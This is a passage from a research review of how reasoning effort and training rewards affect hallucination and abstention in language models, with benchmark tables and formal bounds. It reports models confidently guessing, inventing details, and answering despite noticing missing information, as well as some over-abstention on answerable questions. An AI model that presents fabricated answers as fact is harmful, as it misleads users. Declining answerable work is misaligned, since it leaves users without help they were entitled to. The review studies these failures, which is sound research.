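I(A; R̂ | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

So the final answer can't carry more information about the truth than the model already held. Another standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a limit on accuracy:

P(R̂ ≠ A) ≥ 1 − (I(A; p̂ | c) + ln 2) / ln m

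A declined answer counts as a failure here. For a birthday, m is 365 and ln m is about 5.90. If the model has stored nothing about the date, it must fail at least 1 − 0.69/5.90, or 88%, of the time, however long it reasons. This bound is loose, since a random guess fails 99.7% of the time. If the model has stored the date completely, the right-hand side is negative, so the bound doesn't limit the model's accuracy.

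The same reasoning gives a minimum for wrong answers:

share wrong ≥ share attempted − (I(A; p̂ | c) + ln 2) / ln m

A model that has no information about the dates and attempts 30% of birthday questions must get at least 18% of all the questions wrong. If it attempts 80%, it must get at least 68% wrong. The claim that longer reasoning makes a model attempt more questions comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

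The theorem is sound, but it says only that reasoning cannot extract more information than the model has stored. A direct answer is subject to the same limit and may fall far below it. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 had encoded nearly all the Wikipedia facts they tested but could not directly recall about a third of them. Reasoning could greatly improve recall of such facts without adding information. Zhao and colleagues accept this, and distinguish questions on which a model lacks information from those on which it has the information but needs more computation to use it.

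It is harder to know which kind of question SimpleQA contains, because the researchers did not measure how much the models had stored about each answer. They infer from the lack of improvement that information was scarce, then use that scarcity to explain the lack of improvement. The models might have stored many of these facts and still failed to recall them after long reasoning. Testing whether each fact is stored, then asking about it at several levels of reasoning effort, would distinguish the two explanations.

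One experiment did change the information available to the model. GPT-5 mini answered 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions about obscure facts that normally require searching. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without one, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by over 10 percentage points. Extra reasoning evidently helps much more when the model can bring in new information.

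### Some reasoning compared with none

The comparisons of reasoning effort so far all start with a model that is already reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also compared a small amount of reasoning with little or none, and the results look quite different. The table shows their SimpleQA figures, with the figure for declined answers calculated from the other two figures.

| Model | Right, without → with | Wrong, without → with | Declined, without → with |
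|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% |

Four of the six models gave fewer wrong answers with some reasoning. GPT-5 got twice as many questions right and made fewer errors, which a change in how often it declined could not achieve by itself. The Qwen models became no more accurate but declined much more often. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted more questions and got more wrong.

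Together with the earlier figures, these suggest that the GPT-5 models give fewer wrong answers with a little reasoning, then more as reasoning increases further. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 24.5% with minimal reasoning to 14.9% at low effort, then rose by 9 points at higher effort. That left it with about as many wrong answers as with minimal reasoning, but roughly twice as many right ones. GPT-5 mini made far fewer errors even at high effort than with minimal reasoning. A user who wants facts from these models would do better with low effort than with minimal reasoning.

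Other studies have not always found that errors rise with reasoning effort. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on questions they lack the knowledge to answer, reports higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in ordinary ones. But larger reasoning budgets did not increase the rate, and gpt-oss-20b, the model whose errors rose most in Zhao and colleagues' tests, hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort. However, at medium and high effort it often reached the token limit before finishing, so its hallucination rate may have been lower partly because it gave fewer answers.

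The effect of longer reasoning also depends on the task. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on facts it supplies, so it doesn't measure recall. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer errors about what the text described (1.7%, down from 3.7%) but more about what would happen next (25.2%, up from 20.1%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that predicting events gives a model more opportunity to invent plausible intermediate steps, whereas careful rereading can settle a question about the text.

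### Published figures for commercial models

Public concern about hallucination in reasoning models grew in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. The card compared the two new models with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people.

| Model | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: hallucinated | PersonQA: right | PersonQA: hallucinated |
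|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes both more accurate claims and more false ones. The figures fit this explanation. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, o1 left 37% of PersonQA questions without a definite answer and o3 only 8%. o3's share of right answers was 12 points higher than o1's, and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor results partly to its size, since smaller models know less.

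The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) found the rise from 16% to 33% interesting but doubted that it justified dozens of headlines. He noted that OpenAI seemed to have published no further details of PersonQA. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because all three models reason before answering and they differ in training and size.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the greatest difference at very low reasoning settings. The older model may have made most of its errors at those settings and so had the most room to improve, which would count against the idea that longer reasoning causes errors. But training may instead have improved quick answers more. The Next Web (2026) reported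 that Astra's hallucination rate had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%, but that rate alone doesn't show whether the model answered more questions correctly or declined more often.

Independent tests can separate the two. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The best models at launch scored slightly above zero. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting up. Claude Fable 5.1 got 66% of the questions right one setting below maximum effort and 67% at maximum. For these two models, these increases in effort made almost no difference, much as Zhao and colleagues found with older models.

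In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its AA-Omniscience benchmark. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports a hallucination rate, but it divides wrong answers by the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not by all questions, so the two measures can differ greatly. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a main score of 46, which means it got about 22% of all questions wrong. By the company's measure, its hallucination rate would be about 69%.

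Gemini 4 Carbon, at high effort, led the main ranking with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Those figures imply that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong, and left most of the rest unanswered. It answered fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1 but guessed far less often, although both ran at a high reasoning setting.

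## Reasoning models and questions that have no answer

Reasoning can help a model recall a stored fact, but the model cannot use recall to find out how much a particular dog weighs or which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Unanswerable questions like these test whether reasoning helps a model recognise that it should abstain. They also make models easier to compare because, as *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out, such tests usually classify the question itself, and its type is the same for every model.

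### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones, and covers six reasons to abstain.

| Reason to abstain | Example |
|---|---|
| No known answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
| Outdated knowledge | What is the current audience score of a television series? |
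| Subjective question | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? |
| Missing context | Which of two students wants to study science, if we know only that both saw a counselor? |
| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss a basketball tournament? |

Questions in the third group have answers, but the answers changed after the models were trained. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. The researchers call this abstention recall, but "abstention rate" avoids confusion with recalling facts. Models rarely abstained when they should have answered, so a high rate did not simply mean that a model declined every question.

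To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them.

| Model | Abstention rate | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (ordinary) | 66% | 78% |
| R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B (ordinary) | 71% | 75% |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 43% | 80% |

The paper reports an average drop in abstention of 24%, meaning 24 percentage points. In relative terms, the reasoning models abstained 30% and 39% less often than their ordinary counterparts. They also did worse on unanswerable questions in mathematics and science, the subjects in which reasoning models usually do best.

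Two pairs of models from 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence for a general claim about reasoning. OpenAI's o1, also in the study, abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, close to GPT-4o's 69%, and was more accurate on the answerable ones. It has no non-reasoning counterpart, so we can't tell how reasoning training affected it. But a reasoning model can evidently abstain about as often as a good non-reasoning one.

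The scoring may also have worked against the reasoning models. The grader's 88% accuracy was measured only on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are not reasoning models. Random grading errors would tend to shrink the gap, but the grader may have missed abstentions that reasoning models phrase differently. The researchers also stopped the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and made the model answer. For s1.1, they added "Final Answer:", which could make a model more likely to answer even if its reasoning had just identified missing information.

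### Reasoning budgets and training stages

The limit on reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Raising s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention rate stayed the same or fell. If s1.1 had failed to abstain because it ran out of space, a higher limit should have made it abstain more often. R1 Distill showed a similar pattern on two sets of questions. On the other two, it often stopped before 512 tokens, so the limit made little difference.

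On unanswerable science questions, o1 abstained 63% of the time at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On two sets of mathematics questions, the rate varied by no more than 3 points between effort levels.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers publish a version from each stage of training. Training starts from Llama 3.1 and has three stages: imitating example responses, learning which responses people prefer, and verifiable-reward training (reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program verifies as correct).

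| Abstention rate after each stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 44% | 49% |
| Imitating examples | 43% | 57% |
| Learning preferences | 53% | 67% |
| Verifiable-reward training | 51% | 66% |

The last stage lowered the rate by only 1 or 2 points. The drop in the reasoning models was far larger, so this is weak evidence that rewards of this kind caused it. On questions with missing context, the rate fell sharply during the first stage instead. The researchers suggest that the example responses included few such questions.

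### Comparisons with newer models

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, using a prompt that warned that information might be missing. Overall, the ordinary models were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining. This extends the finding to more model families, but a model that became better at answering and abstained as often as before would also show this pattern.

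The team also tested people, and the 83 participants in the analysis recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance and took about as long over them as over answerable ones. Every reasoning model did worse, but the participants had an easier task because they first saw examples of both kinds of question and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable".

Hybrid models allow a cleaner comparison because reasoning can be switched on or off in the same model. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 13 of them on 300 questions about features added to the video game Minecraft after a cut-off date. These questions have answers, but the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. When the models had no documents to consult, switching reasoning on significantly reduced how often eight of them admitted that they didn't know, by 14 points on average.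 It didn't significantly increase the rate for any of the 13. With documents, the effect varied between models.

Many of the lost abstentions became denials that the item existed. In a version of the test with documents, Qwen3 32B wrote that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and so would give no protection, when it actually gives 4 points. Thakur and colleagues count such a response as a failure because the model could not have known whether the item existed. When they counted denials as abstentions, their finding about reasoning changed. AbstentionBench's grader does count a challenge to the question's premise as an abstention, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

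*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) used 6,069 pairs of images and instructions to test models that plan a robot's actions. Higher reasoning effort made models across the GPT-5.4 family abstain less often, while model size had little effect.

Even the newest models can be poor at detecting that a question has no right answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. On average, the models abstained only 5 percentage points more often after the change. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points). When the right answer was available, ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of the questions and ChatGPT 5.6 Terra on none, so the models differed mainly in how readily they abstained in general. This comparison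 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Mathematics problems with a missing premise

One problem in AbstentionBench describes a man who travels partly by train and partly by car. If he covers 400 km by train, the journey takes 6.5 hours, and if he covers only 200 km by train, it takes half an hour longer. The task is to find both speeds, but the problem doesn't give the total distance. If the distance is 600 km, the train travels at 100 km/h and the car at 80 km/h. If it is 500 km, the speeds are 80 km/h and about 67 km/h.

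s1.1 wrote in its reasoning that the problem didn't give the total distance directly, but it still answered that the train travels at 80 km/h and the car at 100 km/h. Those speeds can't be right for any distance. The journey takes longer when the man uses the train less, so the train must be faster than the car.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define such problems formally. Let F(P, Q) be the set of valid answers to question Q given the premises P, and let P′ be the same premises with one removed. The question has a missing premise if

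|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

The researchers removed one number from each of 582 school mathematics problems, so that the premises no longer gave exactly one answer. They checked that people could not solve the changed problems. The table shows the results for seven of their models.

| Model | Abstention rate | Average tokens, number missing | Average tokens, complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|
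| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | 44.0% | 219 | 246 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B (reasoning) | 24.6% | 2,302 | 519 |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 16.0% | 5,024 | 1,896 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |

The reasoning models generated two to five times as much text when a number was missing, but most abstained less often than the ordinary models. o1 was again the exception, with the highest abstention rate in the table and the shortest responses of the reasoning models. Even the ordinary models answered more than half of these unsolvable problems.

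Models did much better when the fault was obvious. The researchers also paired the text of one problem with the question from another, so that a story about cookies ended with a question about pencils. GPT-4o abstained on 96.3% of these problems and DeepSeek-R1 on 84.3%, but s1.1 abstained on only 57.0%.

AbstentionBench includes questions with all of their context removed, such as "How many bolts in total does it take?" In response to this one, s1.1's reasoning referred to "the bridge we were discussing earlier", although there had been no earlier conversation, and identified it as the Golden Gate Bridge. The reasoning then moved on to the Channel Tunnel and the Three Gorges Dam before the model answered 1,000,000.

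### Doubts in the reasoning that don't reach the answer

Models often detect a missing premise and answer anyway. When asked how fast a ladder was sliding down a wall, s1.1 wrote that the problem didn't give the ladder's length. It then tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres, considered which of the four answer options might fit, and chose 6√2 metres per second.

When Kirichenko and colleagues gave their grader the reasoning as well as the answer, it found more abstentions on unanswerable questions, but also more on answerable ones. This was especially true of s1.1, which its developers designed to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Expressions of doubt alone are therefore weak evidence that a model has recognised an unanswerable question.

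*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure, counting only reasoning that explicitly identified missing or ambiguous information. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking did this on 52.9% of the questions with missing information but abstained on only 21.1%. R1 Distill Qwen 14B did it on 45.3% and abstained on 18.6%.

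Out of every 100 such questions, the Qwen3 model therefore failed to notice the problem in about 47, noticed it but still answered in about 32, and abstained in about 21. If it had abstained every time it noticed a problem, it would still have abstained on only 53% of the questions. Models need to get better at both noticing missing information and acting on it.

When a reasoning model notices that a question lacks necessary information, it tends to do so early. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning. The remaining reasoning could only add assumptions or repeat the same doubts.

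Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five reasoning models unanswerable competition problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. In their main results, the abstention rate ranged from 17% for R1 Distill Llama 8B to 54% for Qwen3-14B. In some failures, the model invented details, such as a $9.99 shipping charge. In others, it repeated the same doubts until it reached the 10,000-token limit. AbstentionBench makes a model answer when it reaches the token limit, which could turn responses like these into guesses.

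The researchers interrupted the repetitive reasoning at the word "wait" and asked for an answer. In more than half of these cases, the model correctly abstained at one or more of the interruptions. It could often explain what was wrong with the problem too, but the request for an explanation had already revealed that the problem was unanswerable. (Signs that a problem is unsolvable also appear in the models' internal activations.)

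### Prompts and training that encourage abstention

Simple instructions can make a large difference. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (instructions that apply to the whole conversation) telling the model to say "I don't know" when there was too little evidence and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions. The researchers doubt that this fixes the underlying problem.

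Gu and colleagues tested a prompt that told the model to check for missing information before solving a problem. They also trained models to first state whether a question was answerable, and to stop if it wasn't.

| | R1 Distill Qwen 14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate, original model | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| Abstention rate, with the prompt | 52.7% | 65.8% |
| Abstention rate, after training | 88.5% | 72.4% |
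| Correct on complete questions, original model | 91.8% | 97.5% |
| Correct on complete questions, with the prompt | 89.1% | 94.0% |
| Correct on complete questions, after training | 86.8% | 93.4% |

The prompt alone more than doubled both models' abstention rates and lowered their accuracy on complete questions by about 3 points. Training raised abstention further, especially in the R1 model, but the trained models also declined to answer 5% to 8% of the questions they should have answered.

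*AQUA-Bench* (2026) used a similar approach with models that answer questions about sound recordings, prompting them to reason step by step about whether a question was answerable. On unanswerable questions about animal sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni's score rose from 20.5% to 59.1%. The prompt both asked for reasoning and warned that there might be no answer, so it is unclear how much each part helped. But evidently a model can still abstain after reasoning when it reasons about whether to answer.

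Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics problems and gave it some credit for abstaining. When the trained model was unsure, it often wrote in its reasoning that it wasn't confident and then answered "I don't know". The benefit carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model's F1 score was 0.677 when the prompt called for the most caution, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size. When the prompt called for only slight caution, the trained model's score fell to 0.472.

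### Asking for the missing information

When a user can reply, a clarifying question is often more helpful than "I don't know". *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether models can choose the right question. Each problem is missing one piece of information, and the model must select the question that would supply it. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, the right question is how many she had to begin with, since the problem already gives the number she ate.

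The leading models tested, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview, chose the right question more than 80% of the time on school mathematics problems, but only 40% to 50% of the time on logic puzzles and on planning how to stack blocks. The logic puzzles had about 38 options on average and the planning problems about 46, compared with three or four for the mathematics problems, which probably explains part of the difference. But models also chose the wrong question for problems they could solve when no information was missing. In the planning problems, they tended not to choose "not sure" even when it was an option.

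## Whether the cause is reasoning or the rewards used in training

Many reasoning models differ from ordinary models both in reasoning at length and in having been trained with verifiable rewards. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describe this kind of reward as objective, usually binary and based on the outcome. Typically a right final answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong number.

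If reasoning models guess too readily, the cause could be the reasoning, the rewards used in training, or both. The difference matters to developers because they can change the rewards without losing the improvement in recall that reasoning brings.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point and any other response earns zero, a model with probability p of being right averages p points by answering and zero by abstaining. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the model's expected score.

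Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, but it may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer containing false claims. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so the pressure to guess comes partly from the benchmarks and not only from the reward in any one stage of training.

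Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer held at 60% confidence scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should decline. At 80% confidence it scores +0.2. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would lower the threshold to 67%.)

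*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which presents a later version of the argument, tests it on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the change. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, GPT-5's average score per question rises from 0.05 to 0.28.

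The researchers then stated the scoring rule in the prompt, and the models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. A model can follow the threshold rule only if it has a reasonable estimate of its chance of being right, and these models were overconfident.

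### Changing the reward

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but only a correct answer earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other models also declined less often after training.

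In a second version, the researchers replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were as follows.

| | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 9% | 99% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) correct | 90% | 85% |
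| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) correct | 72% | 72% |
| Competition problems (AMC 2023) correct | 57% | 50% |

Both versions produced models that reason before answering, so reasoning alone can't explain the difference between them. The drop in abstention from 30% to 8% is harder to interpret, because training may have changed the model's reasoning as well as its willingness to decline. In Tülu 3, the verifiable-reward stage lowered abstention by only 1 or 2 points, so the drop evidently varies in size.

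The 99% figure is weak evidence because a model that declined every factual question would score 100%, and all five sets of answerable questions were mathematical. The method also worked unevenly. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, the smallest model declined only 4% of the word problems, and it learned to abstain only when the share rose to 30%. When half were unanswerable, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from 36% to 25%.

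In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same questions with the same algorithm, changing only the reward, and tested them directly on factual questions. One reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The table gives averages over four sets of questions without documents. The share declined is calculated from the other two figures.

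| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

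This is strong evidence that the reward can determine whether a model guesses. However, Qwen gave about a third fewer right answers with the three-way reward than with the right-or-wrong reward, so it must have declined some questions it could have answered.

The two rewards lead to such different behaviour because of how the algorithm uses them. The model responds to each question several times, and training strengthens the responses that earn more than the group's average. Suppose that out of eight responses one is right, three are wrong and four decline. With the right-or-wrong reward, the average is −0.75 and declining earns −1, so training makes declining less likely. With the three-way reward, the average is −0.25 and declining earns 0, so training makes it more likely.

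Declining earns more than the average reward whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. *TIAR* (2026) derives the same result from the expected reward for answering, 2p − 1, where p is the probability of a correct answer. This reward is negative when p is below 50%. The three-way reward therefore sets Kalai and colleagues' threshold at t = 0.5, even when a different threshold would suit the user better.

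Changing the reward for declining moves the threshold. By the same calculation, a reward of −0.5 puts it at 25% and a reward of +0.5 puts it at 75%. In a test with documents, Llama declined 15.4% of questions when the reward was −0.5, 24.0% when it was 0 and 33.7% when it was +0.5. As the reward rose, its wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%, and its right answers fell from about 58% to 57% and then 51%.

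### Comparing finished models

Studies of models that developers have already released give more confusing results. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 reasoning models with ordinary counterparts and grouped the reasoning models by how they had been trained. Some had first imitated examples of long reasoning and then gone through verifiable-reward training, while others had gone through only one of these stages. The table gives accuracy before and after this training for one pair of models from each group.

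| Training | Pair | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Rewards only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Imitation only | Llama 3.1 8B → R1 Distill Llama 8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

All four models trained both by imitation and with rewards improved on both question sets. The three trained only with rewards did worse on TriviaQA, and the five trained only by imitation did worse on average across the two sets. Yao and colleagues conclude that using both stages in sequence reduces hallucination and that using either stage alone increases it.

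But they measured accuracy, which can fall because a model gives more wrong answers, declines more often or never finishes. DeepMath-Zero, which was trained only with rewards, got stuck returning to the same flawed line of reasoning in 17.8% of its incorrect SimpleQA outputs, compared with 5.6% for a model trained with both stages. In one case the model repeated an invented quotation endlessly and never answered.

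The researchers also acknowledge that they did not train the models, so differences in data and settings could explain the results. One of the four successes, Qwen3-32B, is a hybrid model that they tested with reasoning on and off. Its 4-point gain on TriviaQA therefore reflects the effect of reasoning.

Li and Ng (2025) conclude instead, in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, that training models to reason with reinforcement learning makes them hallucinate more. A 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, treats the disagreement as unresolved. But the results on the two sides are compatible, because the teams gave DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 different tests.

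A model can become better at recalling obscure facts and worse at rejecting plausible falsehoods. R1 recalled facts better than V3 on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. But in Li and Ng's tests, R1 gave truthful answers to 45.2% of TruthfulQA questions, which target common misconceptions, compared with 53.0% for V3. It also did worse at judging which of two candidate answers was correct (51.8% against 70.6%).

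Li and Ng's evidence against reinforcement learning is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Four of their six reasoning models learned by imitating R1's reasoning and had no large-scale reinforcement learning of their own. One of these, R1 Distill Qwen 7B, chose the correct one of two answers only 11.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so many of its failures may reflect trouble with the task's format. In the same results, OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on all three hallucination tests.

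They also offer a mathematical explanation. When a model has a small chance p of being right, a reward of 1 or 0 gives it almost no signal. Most attempts change nothing, and an occasional success causes a large update. The variance of the updates is roughly (1 − p)/p times the square of the average update, which is 99 times when p is 1%. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training never moves it away from that answer.

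This explains why training may fail to correct an error, but not why a model would start guessing, because training may fail for the same reason to change a model that always says "I don't know."

Li and Ng's remedy is to reward the reasoning as well as the answer. A separate model checks each sentence of the reasoning against Wikipedia passages and scores it +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at choosing between two answers rose from 48.0% to 83.0%, and its score on school mathematics rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. A model can apparently learn to reason through reinforcement learning without becoming less truthful.

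### Evidence that reasoning matters too

Rewards can't be the whole explanation, because the amount of reasoning changes how often a model answers even when its training stays the same. In tests by Zhao, Hooi and Ng, for example, gpt-oss-20b declined far fewer questions at high reasoning effort.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports a direct test of reasoning during training, though it concerns software tools instead of facts. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools, once with a reasoning step before each action and once without, keeping the data, reward and settings the same. They then gave both models requests for which no suitable tool existed. When no tool was available, the model that reasoned invented or misused one in 90.2% of cases, compared with 41.4% for the model that acted directly. When the only available tool was irrelevant, the figures were 100% and 63.6%.

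Reasoning clearly made a difference, but perhaps by making the training more effective. The model that reasoned earned an average reward of 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the model that didn't, so it had learned the rewarded behaviour better. If the reward encouraged tool use, a model that learned more from it would also overuse tools more. However, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that tool hallucination also rose when the researchers turned reasoning on through the prompt alone.

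Training may still determine how reasoning affects a model's answers. Longer reasoning made gpt-oss-20b guess more often, but it made Grok-3 mini decline to answer more often. Thakur and colleagues found a similar split when they gave hybrid models documents to consult. Switching reasoning on raised correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points in six Qwen3 models and lowered it by 11.6 points in the other seven models. Differences in training are a natural explanation for these opposite effects, although the models also differ in other ways.

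Further training does not always make models less cautious. Tsvilodub and colleagues gave reasoning models additional reinforcement learning with three different rewards, and all three improved abstention on questions with missing information. One reward was for accuracy alone, and training with it lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A right-or-wrong reward can encourage abstention if abstaining counts as right for some of the training questions, as Song and colleagues' experiment also shows.

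### Training models to abstain

The three-way reward can favour the right behaviour and still cause the opposite problem in training, too much abstention. In *KARL* (2026), a right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention early in training, while a fixed three-way reward made abstention rise rapidly and accuracy fall. Once every response to a question is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and the algorithm gets no signal to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

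*TIAR* addresses the problem by setting the reward for declining a question to 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the share of the model's attempts at that question that are right. The model earns 1 point for declining a question it always gets wrong and loses 1 point for declining one it always gets right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests fixed rewards of different sizes. It finds that moderate rewards can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

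*REIN* (2026) rewards abstention only when none of the model's sampled attempts is right. Its measure of hallucination fell by 58% to 72%, while the models still answered 86% to 91% of the questions on average. Accuracy on the questions they attempted rose by 6.6% to 14.2%, though some of that gain may come from skipping the hardest ones. The tests covered mathematics and commonsense reasoning, so they provide little evidence about obscure facts.

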